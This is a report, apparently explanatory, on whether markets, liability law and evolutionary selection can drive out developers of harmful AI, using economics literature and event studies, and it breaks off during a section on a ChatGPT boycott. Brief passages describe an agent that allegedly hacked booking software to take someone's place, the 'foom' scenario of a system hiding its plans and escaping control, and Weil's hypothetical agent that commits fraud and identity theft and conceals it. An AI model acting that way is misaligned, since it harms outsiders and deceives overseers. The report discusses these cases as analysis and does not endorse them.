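# Whether markets, law and evolution constrain the developers of harmful AI systems

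## The argument that dangerous developers will be driven out

Some economists and legal scholars argue that markets and the law will deal with dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). A company that releases harmful systems will lose money as customers leave and courts and regulators penalize it, so it will either become more careful or be replaced by a more careful rival. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, a page on AISafety.info, which is run by specialists and volunteers concerned with the effects of future AI, illustrates the idea with a household robot. Its owner asks it to put a knife in the dishwasher, but it malfunctions and stabs the owner. The family sues the manufacturer and buys another brand next time. Other buyers do the same, and over the years manufacturers learn to prevent such malfunctions.

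In this report, a "developer" is a company or person that builds an AI system and decides on its release. "Harmful" covers harms of very different severity. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case from Australia that falls near the bottom of the scale. A man asked his AI agent, a program that acts on websites and accounts for its user, to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away somebody else's place to make room for him. Bad advice also falls near the bottom, as does an AI sales agent that defames a competitor, an example from the policy writer Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The deaths that lawsuits allege ChatGPT contributed to are higher up. Mass casualties are at the top. Ball mentions an accidental pandemic that starts in a drug company's AI-run research,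 and some researchers fear the death of everyone. The argument may hold for small harms and fail for the largest, because people survive small harms, even when they are repeated many times, and can complain about them.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known proponent of this argument is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He gave his fullest statement of it in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay opposing a proposed six-month halt to AI research. Hanson expects AI to arrive under what he calls "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AI systems, change is rapid but mostly gradual, and the best system in each field has rivals about as good. He argues that law and competition push suppliers to make systems that behave lawfully and give customers more of what they want. If a system turns out to act on values that nobody intended,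 the harm falls mostly on its makers and their customers, so both have good reason to test for trouble. Hanson compares the worst failures to military coups and to managers who steal from a firm's owners, which are bad but usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

He accepts that firms sometimes cheat customers in ways customers cannot detect, or pollute a little, but thinks these exceptions are rare. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require developers to carry insurance.

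The argument rests on standard economics, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out. If buyers know how safe each product is and prefer the safer ones, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. The firm that sells it also loses reputation and invites lawsuits and new regulation. A firm that plans to stay in business for long therefore has selfish reasons to spend on safety, and if everyone had perfect information, it would spend the amount that is best for society. But the paper, written when all three were at OpenAI, also argues that these incentives look weaker in AI than in other industries.

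John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is more optimistic. In his essay *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he writes that society will adapt to AI "As we always have. Competition." In his account, government enforces the rule of law, and institutions find and remedy problems as they occur. He means more than consumer choice, since the essay's summary in *The Digitalist Papers*, the Stanford HAI collection that carried it, refers to free competition in civil society, the media and academia. On a Cato Institute podcast that was mostly about jobs, Cochrane was asked about cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse. He replied that early aeroplanes were dangerous too, and that people found and fixed the problems along the way without a regulator telling Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He also said that anyone who wants to regulate AI should first document a market failure.

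Others hold milder versions of this view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, favours what he calls permissionless innovation. *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to handle specific abuses. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom O'Reilly quotes, regards AI as a normal technology and its safety as "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions". He therefore accepts a larger role for regulation than Cochrane does.

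Lawyers tend to trust tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article, defends long-standing general law, including tort law, against hurried rules for new technology. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that regulators who write rules in advance need some agreement about how dangerous AI is, which experts lack. A court can wait for an actual injury and make the developer pay for it, so the penalty grows with the risk even if nobody could estimate the risk beforehand. Weil does not think current law is good enough for this, and he helped design a Rhode Island bill to close one gap in it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in an article for a Yale law journal, gives a qualified defence of existing negligence law and expects that tort law will mostly govern advanced AI until regulation arrives. Ball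 would prefer contracts that divide the risk between developer and customer in advance. Members of this camp therefore disagree about whether the present rules are enough.

### Five premises

Taken apart, the argument has five premises, and a kind of harm that breaks any one of them escapes the conclusion.

1. People notice the harm and trace it to the developer.
2. The cost of the harm returns to that developer, through lost sales, damages or official sanctions.
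3. That cost exceeds what the developer gained by being careless.
4. The cost arrives before any irreversible harm.
5. Careless developers then reform, or more careful ones replace them.

The household robot meets all five conditions so easily that they are hard to notice. The injury is obvious, the maker's name is on the casing, the victim is a paying customer, a single injury does not stop the courts from working, and the shop sells other robots.

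It is harder to trace harm to one company when other firms build on a developer's model. Axios lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task, any of whom might share responsibility. Responsibility is even harder to divide with open models, which a business can take and build on by itself. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that courts do not always need to see inside a system to assign blame. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Her example is a visible event at a known time and place, whereas Askell and colleagues have in mind harms with no such moment, such as a slow loss of trust in online sources, for which it would be difficult to hold any one company liable.

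Whether a developer bears the consequences of harm depends heavily on who was hurt. Customer harm falls on people who bought or used the product, such as the stabbed owner, who could punish the maker by shopping elsewhere. Third-party harm falls on people who did neither, such as the person who lost a place in the fitness class and had no subscription to cancel. A single fault can cause both. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake problem that endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Weil accepts that the market gives harmed users some leverage, since they can go to a competitor, but he thinks outsiders have none and need the law.

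Whether a developer must pay for harm its system causes depends on the liability rule a court applies. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Courts use this rule for car accidents, where they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts use this rule for unusual and dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

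Hanson, in the blog post *Foom Liability*, and Weil, in the magazine Noema, both used those examples, and both want strict liability for at least some AI harms. One reason, Hanson says, is that nobody yet knows what proper care would look like. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Even the robot's owner may face a similar burden. Ball notes that since 1998 an influential American guide for judges has assessed flaws in a product's design by weighing risk against usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. A family whose robot followed its faulty design exactly would have to argue that the design's risks outweighed its usefulness.

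The third premise depends on whether the expected penalty exceeds what a developer saves by taking the risk. If a developer saves $10 million by skipping a round of tests, and thereby runs a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 million judgment, the expected penalty is $5 million and skipping the tests is profitable. If a court would triple the damages, the expected penalty rises to $15 million and running the tests becomes cheaper. Courts can raise the penalty in this way through punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and are meant to punish or deter. Hanson recommends them where much harm would otherwise go unpunished, with a formula that raises the sum as an incident comes closer to a loss of control. He would also require insurance where the harm could exceed the developer's wealth.

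Older industries offer some reason to think that developers can lose more than they gain by neglecting safety. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Because regulation is part of that explanation, the precedent gives little support to the view that developers can be constrained without it.

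Proponents rely on small failures coming before catastrophic ones. Hanson's post concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control before they notice anything wrong. He argues that this scenario requires so many things to happen together that there should be many near misses for every full catastrophe. These would be smaller accidents of the same kind, after which people could still sue, regulate and learn. For instance, a system might try to hide its plans and fail. Penalties for near misses would also give owners a reason to prevent the worst case. The safety researcher Rohin Shah said in a 2019 interview that he expected something similar, and that people would presumably learn from the early failures, as they had begun to do with unfair algorithms. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the passage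 and reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how a future system might fail.

AISafety.info similarly objects that the argument assumes AI systems will stay within the existing legal order. If an AI system dismantled the courts, customers could not then switch to a competing product. Hanson, who has long cared more about AI systems obeying a shared law than about their having the right values, does not expect AI systems to overturn the legal order, because he expects progress to come in many small and widely spread steps. Much of the disagreement over the fourth premise is about whether that forecast is right.

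The last premise requires that customers have a better developer to switch to and are willing to switch. There is some sign of both. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has assured corporate buyers through its safety-first positioning that its models are less risky than those of competitors. Business is therefore going to a developer with a reputation for care, which supports the premise if that reputation is accurate. However, after users protested at losing the manner of a model they were used to, Narayanan called changes in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost". People who are attached to a product will put up with more from it before they leave.

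### Selection and deterrence

Careless firms can disappear or become more careful, and these are separate processes. Selection pressure is any force that makes some kinds of firm or system survive, grow or attract imitators more than others. If the robot's maker changes nothing, loses its buyers and closes, the robots still on sale are safer on average, even though no one has changed a design. Deterrence is a change in behaviour that someone makes in advance to avoid an expected penalty. If a second manufacturer, which has never hurt anyone, reads about the verdict and fits its robot with a sensor that stops the arm near human skin, safety improves without any firm closing. The first maker would also count as deterred if it redesigned its robot after the trial to avoid another one.

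Most of the legal writers describe deterrence. Contributors to Lawfare say the prospect of costly judgments and settlements can lead companies to adopt better safety practices, though they give tort law only a subsidiary role in governing advanced AI. Calo thinks negligence suits can lead AI companies to strengthen their testing and controls, much as such suits have done in computer security. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a forum post, extends the reasoning to misuse. It argues that millions of users will never all be careful all of the time, so only the designer can prevent misuse on a large scale, and that a designer who has to pay for misuse will look for the dangers beforehand. Hanson's "law and competition" covers both deterrence and the driving out of dangerous developers, without distinguishing between the two.

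Deterrence requires managers to foresee a penalty and take it seriously, but it can work before anyone is harmed. Selection requires no foresight, but it works only after harm has happened and has cost some firms enough that they shrink or close while others carry on. Only deterrence, then, could help prevent a disaster that has no precedent. Ball doubts that it would, although he thinks the advocates of liability have a point about ordinary harms. He writes that the costs of a catastrophe are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them.

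## What selection needs in order to remove careless firms

Economists first applied selection to firms to address a problem with textbook theory, which assumed that firms choose the most profitable course even though managers cannot work out what that is. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that the economy sorts firms whether or not their managers calculate well. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are on that road. They look far-sighted, but they were just lucky. In the same way, firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

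In Alchian's account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, and it gets one by being better than its actual rivals. He did not claim that this process finds the best firms. If every AI developer were careless, selection would keep the most profitable of them. As the economists Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection*, selection can work only on kinds of behaviour that some firm already shows.

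Alchian also thought luck mattered a great deal, and he used a calculation by the mathematician Borel to illustrate this. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a company's long survival proves little about its management unless we know how many companies started out. Alchian wrote that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky rather than to logical, careful, fact-gathering individuals". By "careful" he meant careful reasoning rather than safety, but a developer that skips its tests and happens to have no accident is also venturesome and lucky in his sense.

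Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit, because a firm that behaves otherwise will tend to lose resources and go under. He thought this held even if the successful firms made their decisions by habit or chance. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a review of evolutionary theories of business, calls this the extreme form of the argument. Friedman allowed that a losing business can carry on if somebody adds resources from outside, and this one exception matters for AI.

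### The objections to Friedman

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in a Yale dissertation by building simple mathematical models of an industry under selection. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the critique as an attempt to identify when selection could favour profit-maximizers.

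Winter extended this work with Richard Nelson. Their models include a case in which Friedman is right, as Blume and Easley explain. In this case, prices are fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their own profits. One way of running a firm is always the most profitable, and the firms that use it come to dominate. But Winter and Nelson (1982) also point out in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that the most profitable way of running a firm may change with market conditions. Extra testing, for example, might be profitable while customers are nervous but lose money once they are impatient for the next model. Blume and Easley found that when prices respond to the growth of firms, inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones.

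In the evolutionary tradition, according to *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024), competition selects among firms, and the lasting differences in capability lie in the firms themselves. Large companies make most everyday decisions by standard procedure, and Winter thinks one can defend managers who leave much of the company on "automatic pilot" while they attend to other things. Such procedures make firms differ from one another for years. A developer's testing and release habits would be differences of this sort.

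Maximizing profit can also make a firm less likely to survive. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm with uncertain income, whose owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep. An owner who wants the greatest profit pays out everything above a certain reserve, because money kept beyond that point earns too little. Since the reserve is capped, a run of losses is practically certain to exhaust it eventually, and the firm fails. A firm that steadily pays out less than it earns on average has some chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all the survivors after a long time will be firms that did not maximize profit.

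This is somewhat reassuring for a developer that gives up profit for the sake of caution, since doing so does not by itself doom the firm. But in the model, a financial reserve helps a firm survive, and a developer can have a large reserve and a dangerous product. Dutta and Radner also found that the profit-seeking owner avoids risk when the firm is close to ruin and takes more risk as the reserve grows.

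### The conditions

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. For firms, luck and changing technology add two more requirements. Markets will remove careless developers only if all of the following hold.

1. Developers differ in how careful they are.
2. A careful developer stays careful, and a careless one careless, for long enough to feel the results.
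3. Care improves a developer's chance of surviving and growing, by more than it costs.
4. There are enough developers and enough accidents for the results to reflect care more than luck.
5. The sorting happens faster than the technology changes.

Selection can remove careless firms only if carelessness hurts the whole company, because a company survives or fails as a whole. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* applies to firms the biological idea that a harmful trait can spread by "hitchhiking" on a useful one. A developer with an excellent product and poor safety practices could prosper because of the product, and the poor practices would spread too.

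The same review describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on both skill and luck. The luck tends to persist from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from luck, and selection can end up working against the most skilled firms.

Alchian's example of the travellers shows why the pace of change matters. If somebody moves the petrol to a different road, drivers stranded there can set off again and those who had been doing well run out, though no driver's judgement has changed. A developer's safety record with one generation of AI systems may be an equally poor guide to its record with the next.

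### Growth against accidents

A small calculation shows how demanding the requirement that care should pay can be. Suppose careless firms grow by 40% a year, because they release sooner and test less, and careful firms grow by 25%. Every year each careless firm has a chance *q* of an accident that closes it, and careful firms never have such accidents. On average the careless group then grows by a factor of 1.40(1 − *q*) a year and the careful group by a factor of 1.25. Careful firms gain market share only if

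1.40(1 − *q*) < 1.25,

which means that *q* must exceed 0.15/1.40, or about 10.7%. A careless firm would have to run more than a one-in-ten risk of ruin every year before the market began to turn against firms of its kind. The table starts the two groups at equal size and follows them for ten years.

| Yearly chance of a fatal accident | Careless firms closed after ten years | Careless firms' market share after ten years |
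|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 72% |
| 5% | 40% | 65% |
| 10% | 65% | 52% |
| 15% | 80% | 38% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

If careless firms face a 5% yearly risk of closure, about 40% of them have closed after a decade, while no careful firm has. Careless firms still hold about 65% of the market, because each surviving careless firm has grown 29-fold and each careful firm only ninefold. The number of closures is therefore a misleading measure of whether the market selects against carelessness. At a 15% yearly risk, selection does reduce the careless firms' share, but it takes about 45 years to bring it down to a tenth of the market.

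The result depends on how badly an accident harms a firm and on how much faster careless firms grow. If a firm loses a year's growth after an accident instead of closing, the yearly risk has to exceed 37.5% before careful firms gain share. If accidents do close firms, but customers or insurers reward careful firms enough that they grow by 35% a year, a yearly risk of 3.6% is enough. Rewarding care can therefore help careful firms as much as making accidents more damaging does.

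The calculation leaves out some things that would make matters worse for careful firms. It assumes that an accident hurts only the firm responsible, but a bad enough accident could frighten customers away from every developer. It also assumes that each firm's behaviour stays the same, although a careful firm that is falling behind may cut its own testing.

### How strongly real markets select

Studies of real industries suggest that markets select firms by profitability. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) examined American plants making simple products such as concrete and gasoline, for which output could be measured separately from price. Plants were more likely to survive if they were efficient or faced strong demand, and demand mattered more. A plant with strong demand could therefore outlast a more efficient one. Markets favor care that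 protects outsiders even less than they favor efficiency, because such care raises a firm's costs without adding to its profit unless customers, courts or regulators make it profitable.

Competition can also improve firms without closing many of them. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) found that American car dealers chose better among contracts where competition was stronger. This does not seem to be because poor decision-makers went out of business. The pattern remained when the analysis covered only surviving dealers, under four measures of local market concentration, and a separate analysis of closures gave no sign that they explained it. As the study notes, looking only at survivors probably exaggerates how much dealers in general improved, since those that closed may have been the ones that could not or would not change. The study cites a similar finding by Backus (2020) that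 competition in the ready-mix concrete industry raised productivity through changes inside firms, such as better management, and not through selection.

Weak firms can last a long time. *The survival of start-ups in time of crisis* (2019) treats it as well established that firms differ widely in size, productivity, growth and chance of survival, which would be surprising if competition quickly removed the weaker ones. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* gives two possible reasons. In models by Carroll and Harrison, competition among organisations takes a very long time to settle, and a stronger strategy may never displace a weaker one that became established early. Barnett's theory is that large organisations have institutional advantages that protect them from failure, so they survive more often even when they are poor competitors. He found that large survivors put less competitive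 pressure on other organisations, which is consistent with his theory.

Selection is stronger in some industries than in others. *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity* (2024) compares sectors by their returns to scale, or how much output rises when a firm increases all its inputs. Sectors with higher returns to scale have fewer remaining firms and a larger gap between average productivity and that of the least productive firms, which the paper interprets as a sign of tougher selection. In its model, high markups (prices well above cost) weaken selection because they help less productive firms survive.

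### Frontier AI

Conditions are mostly unfavourable to this kind of sorting among the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Training such a system costs an enormous amount, while serving one more customer costs little, so there is room for only a handful of developers. Selection might well be strong in such an industry, as it seems to be in sectors with large economies of scale. But few firms also means few trials. If a thousand careless firms each have a 5% yearly risk of closing, about four hundred will close within ten years. With only three such firms, there is about a one-in-five chance that none closes, in which case all three will be 29 times their original size.

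When there are few firms, they also have market power, which changes which ones survive. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can outlast profit-maximizing rivals by giving up some profit. This lowers its own chance of survival, but it can still outlast them if its behaviour hurts them more. For example, a rich developer might sell below cost until a more cautious competitor ran out of money. Its survival would then not be evidence that it was careful or even efficient.

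Outside funding weakens the link between the harm a firm causes and whether it closes. Investors and large technology companies have funded years of heavy spending at AI developers in the hope of later profit, which is the exception Friedman allowed. A careless developer's survival therefore depends partly on what its investors believe. Overly optimistic investors can keep it in business, but if investors foresaw every lawsuit and lost customer, they could refuse to fund it before anyone got hurt. Selection would then happen sooner than under Alchian's account, in which firms are sorted by past profit.

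Blume and Easley show that investors who misjudge risks eventually lose their money and influence if markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible outcome, and if investors are equally patient. This can fail when markets are incomplete. Optimists may bid the price of an asset so high that sensible investors choose to spend more now and save less, so their wealth dwindles. AI is surely closer to this second case, since nobody can trade claims on every way an AI system might go wrong.

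Careful and careless habits also move from firm to firm. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and developers quickly adopt one another's training methods and product ideas. When a careless developer closes, its careless practices may survive, because its engineers can take their ways of working to competitors and copies of its models may stay in use. Safety practices can spread in the same ways.

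Speed is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Leading developers replace their main models within months, but in the table, even careless firms with a 20% yearly risk of ruin still hold a quarter of the market after ten years. In *Interpreting Economic Change*, Dosi and Winter (2000) hold that new technology and new ways of organizing can appear at any time in an evolving industry, and that a theory of growth has to explain, among other things, how fast markets select among firms. By the time the market had removed the developers who built chatbots carelessly, the dangerous product might be an agent that runs a company's accounts.

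### Learning from other firms' failures

Few of these obstacles would matter much if developers learned from each other's accidents, because the whole industry could then learn from a handful of visible failures without any firm going out of business. In Cochrane's example, people made early aeroplanes safer as problems appeared, without needing bad manufacturers to go bankrupt first. The car dealers and concrete producers also improved mainly through changes within existing firms. Alchian expected firms to change as well as to go out of business. He thought they would copy whatever successful rivals had in common, and that imitation does for firms what heredity does for living things.

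Learning of this kind can outweigh the advantage of carelessness. In the earlier example with a 5% yearly risk, careless firms were winning. If fear of an accident led a little over 6% of the surviving careless firms to become careful each year, the careless group would grow no faster than 25% a year. The careful group would grow by 25% and also gain the converts, so its share would rise every year. A few alarming accidents might persuade that many firms, especially in an industry so small that every manager hears of every accident.

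Firms copy successful firms, and careless firms usually look successful. In the same example, 19 out of 20 careless firms get through any given year without an accident and grow faster than every careful firm. A manager looking for a firm to copy would probably choose one of them, so imitation would turn careful firms into careless ones. Alchian noticed that people call a firm that breaks the usual rules an innovator if it succeeds and reckless if it fails.

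Learning from one's own mistakes also has limits. It works only if a firm can tell whether a trial succeeded. That is hard in a changing environment, because the firm cannot compare this year's result with what another choice would have produced. Even in a stable environment, a firm may stop searching before it finds the best option. Alchian compared such a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper that climbs to the top of one rock and never finds the top of the pile. A developer that patches its system after each complaint might end up with the safest version of a poor design. Learning should therefore work best for frequent, visible accidents with an obvious cause, like the household robot's stabbing.

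Statistical evidence that firms learn from failure is weaker than it may appear. Researchers often count the failures a firm has had so far and check whether its performance improves as the count rises. Bennett and Snyder show that this method will find an improvement even where no learning has taken place. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the review that introduces their paper, also describes a "competency trap", in which an organisation becomes good at something that later conditions make unsuitable. For example, a developer might become expert at stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, then rely on the same checks for an agent that can act without approval.

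## When customers punish harm and when they pay for it

Selection and learning can make firms safer only if harm costs the firm that caused it. Courts and regulators can impose that cost, but so can customers who leave, suppliers who demand payment in advance and investors who ask for a higher return. These people act in their own interest, whether or not the firm has broken a law. Evidence from older industries suggests that they impose large losses on a firm that has hurt them, but very small ones if it has hurt somebody else.

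### How economists measure a lost reputation

Nobody can count the customers who quietly decide not to buy from a firm, so economists use its share price, which depends on what investors expect the firm to earn. If investors think bad news will drive customers away, the price falls as soon as the news arrives.

An event study measures that fall. The researcher uses several months of past prices to estimate how the firm's shares usually move with the market, and then calculates how far they should have moved on the day of the news. The difference between that figure and the actual movement is the abnormal return. The researcher converts it into money and subtracts the firm's fines, damages and repair costs. The rest is the reputational loss, which is the fall in value from worse terms with customers, suppliers and investors.

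Suppose a chemical company worth $2 billion has a spill. Its shares fall by 2.5% on a day when the market's movement would explain a fall of 0.5%. The abnormal return is −2%, a loss of $40 million in market value. If the company will pay $10 million in fines and damages and $25 million for the cleanup, the remaining $5 million is its reputational loss. If those bills total $40 million, an event study would detect no reputational loss.

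The reputational loss is what remains after the legal costs are subtracted, so any error in estimating those costs makes it wrong too. It also reflects what investors expected customers to do, which may differ from what customers did.

### Dirty rivers and false accounts

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to companies that broke environmental laws. The companies' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more, so investors were pricing in little beyond those penalties.

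*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier working paper on the same question, covers 283 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 1991. In one, a Kerr-McGee storage tank burst and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. The average abnormal return was −1.58% when the first press report contained only an allegation, and −1.92% when it announced a charge or a lawsuit. Fines and damages averaged $9.4 million, and cleanup or forced compliance averaged about $60 million. The medians were $600,000 and $8 million, so a few very expensive cases account for much of the averages.

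The working paper also explains why reputation might do so little here. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, it harms fishermen downstream rather than its customers, who still get metal plating as good as before and have no direct reason to pay less for it.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis, confirmed its results and extended it to more recent cases. In those cases, reputational losses were still statistically insignificant on average, and the abnormal returns were smaller. Legal penalties, the one penalty polluters did face, had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

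Firms that deceive investors fare very differently. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 actions that the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002 against firms for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, and the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large.

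This study also had to subtract the part of the fall in share prices that corrected for the firms' exaggerated profits. On average the firms lost 38% of their market value. For a firm worth $100 million before the news, that is $38 million, of which about $9 million corrects the false accounts, $3 million covers expected legal penalties and $25 million is lost reputation. The loss was larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that the parties honor because they want to keep doing business with each other.

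These studies suggest that markets punish firms for harming the people they trade with, but mostly not for harming third parties. Weil assumed this pattern when he argued that outsiders need the law. It is also a problem for Hanson's view that harm to outsiders is a rare exception, because liability would have to provide nearly all the constraint in those cases.

The comparison has weaknesses. Accounting fraud is about the most favourable case for market punishment, because its victims are investors, who also set the share price. Much of the $25 million may reflect more expensive loans and shareholders' distrust, with few customers leaving. The two groups of firms also differ in more than whom they harmed, because fraud reveals that managers are dishonest, whereas a burst tank may mean only that they were unlucky or careless.

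Evidence on defective products is closer to the case of an AI system that hurts its user. According to the 1999 working paper, earlier research had found reputational losses after product recalls and false advertising as well as fraud. The paper also mentions the retailer Sears, which suffered financially after systematic fraud was discovered at some of its car-repair centres. Firms thus seem to lose some reputation when they harm customers, not only when they harm shareholders.

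Some polluters can still be exceptions when the average is close to zero. Boycotts happen, and towns may resist the next incinerator from a company with a bad record. But across the hundreds of cases in the event studies, such reactions were too rare or too weak to matter much.

### When customers want the harm

In some markets, customers want the thing that harms other people, and competition then makes the harm worse. By contrast, customers of a polluting factory are at worst indifferent to the pollution.

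Vehicle inspection is the best-studied example. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars emit too much pollution. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a garage that fails a car may lose the owner's business, including repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. The people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction. Cheating is easy on older cars, because a mechanic can adjust the engine for the length of the test or test a cleaner car instead.

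*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 New York facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Cars might have been cleaner in areas with many garages, so the study also compared two types of test. Cars built before 1996 have a tailpipe test, which is easy to manipulate, while a computer in newer cars reports faults directly. Competition raised leniency significantly more for the older cars, as one would expect if garages were cheating.

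New garages were more lenient than established ones when facing competition. They had few regular customers and a poor chance of surviving, and leniency was a way to enter the market. Garages whose customers were less likely to leave responded less to competition.

The New York effect is modest. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, point out that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by less than 0.1 percentage points, from about 93%. They suggest that most New York garages already had so many rivals that another made little difference. Measuring the effect of competition would require observing a market as competitors first enter it.

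Chile made that possible because about half of its inspection markets have a single operator, and the government decides when to let in another. Barahona and colleagues followed more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, comparing the same vehicles and the same firms before and after a competitor entered. The existing firm's smog-test pass rate rose from 90% to about 95%, so it rejected only half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the competitor opened, which suggests that firms were building a reputation for easy passes in advance. The effect was strongest where the competitor ended a monopoly.

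Air-quality monitors in these markets recorded about 20% more pollution after the new firm entered. Road accidents did not measurably increase, even though the pass rate for safety checks had also risen by about five points. Barahona and colleagues suggest that this is because drivers notice bad brakes while driving, and then repair them or drive more carefully. If this is right, drivers limited the harm that threatened them but not the pollution that harmed other people. But accidents have so many causes that a small increase could easily go undetected.

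Researchers still disagree about how much damage lenient smog tests do. Barahona and colleagues cite a California study by Sanders and Sandler (2020), which found that repairing cars after a failed test had no measurable effect on air pollution. The evidence that competition makes inspectors more lenient is stronger than the evidence on how that leniency affects air pollution.

The Chilean paper recommends giving each local market to one operator, because firms cheated despite intensive enforcement. Few people would propose a monopoly as the safest way to build AI, but the result is still relevant because it shows that competition supplies whatever customers reward. More rivals should mean more safety if customers reward safety, but if they reward a product that helps them and harms others, a firm that refuses to sell it loses business to one that will.

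AI systems have many ways to benefit their users by harming other people. Weil imagines a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it has done. The user doesn't complain, because the business is profitable and the 
crimes are hidden. Even a user who knew about them might still recommend the product.

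### What business buyers want from an AI developer

The case for market discipline in AI is strongest with business customers, because an unreliable system harms them directly. If an agent deletes a bank's records, for example, the bank suffers first. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, developers can sell the results of their safety work to these companies.

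These buyers also have the leverage to press for what they want. According to the research firm Sacra, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue. A complaint from one of those five would quickly reach Anthropic's leadership.

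However, a bank wants an AI system that is reliable for the bank. It will pay for tests that stop an agent from corrupting its accounts, and it may pay for tests that stop the agent from harming outsiders who could sue the bank. It has little reason to pay extra to reduce the chance that the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. Some techniques, such as training a model to follow instructions precisely, protect both the bank and the public. Where protecting the public takes separate work, a business buyer is in much the same position as the electroplater's customers.

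Business buyers also care about things other than safety. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to data retention problems and a period when its models were less impressive than its rivals', neither of which concerns harm to outsiders. The Pentagon, a very large customer, dropped Anthropic in February 2026 because the company refused to loosen its safeguards on military use.

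### The ChatGPT boycott

Economists could not run an event study on Anthropic during that dispute because the company had no publicly traded shares. It did not register to sell any until October 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The available evidence comes from firms that count app users or analyse card payments.

When OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, some ChatGPT users called for a boycott. The deal had not made ChatGPT any worse for them, so they were objecting on principle or on behalf of other people. Their protest tests whether customers will punish a developer for something that does not hurt them.

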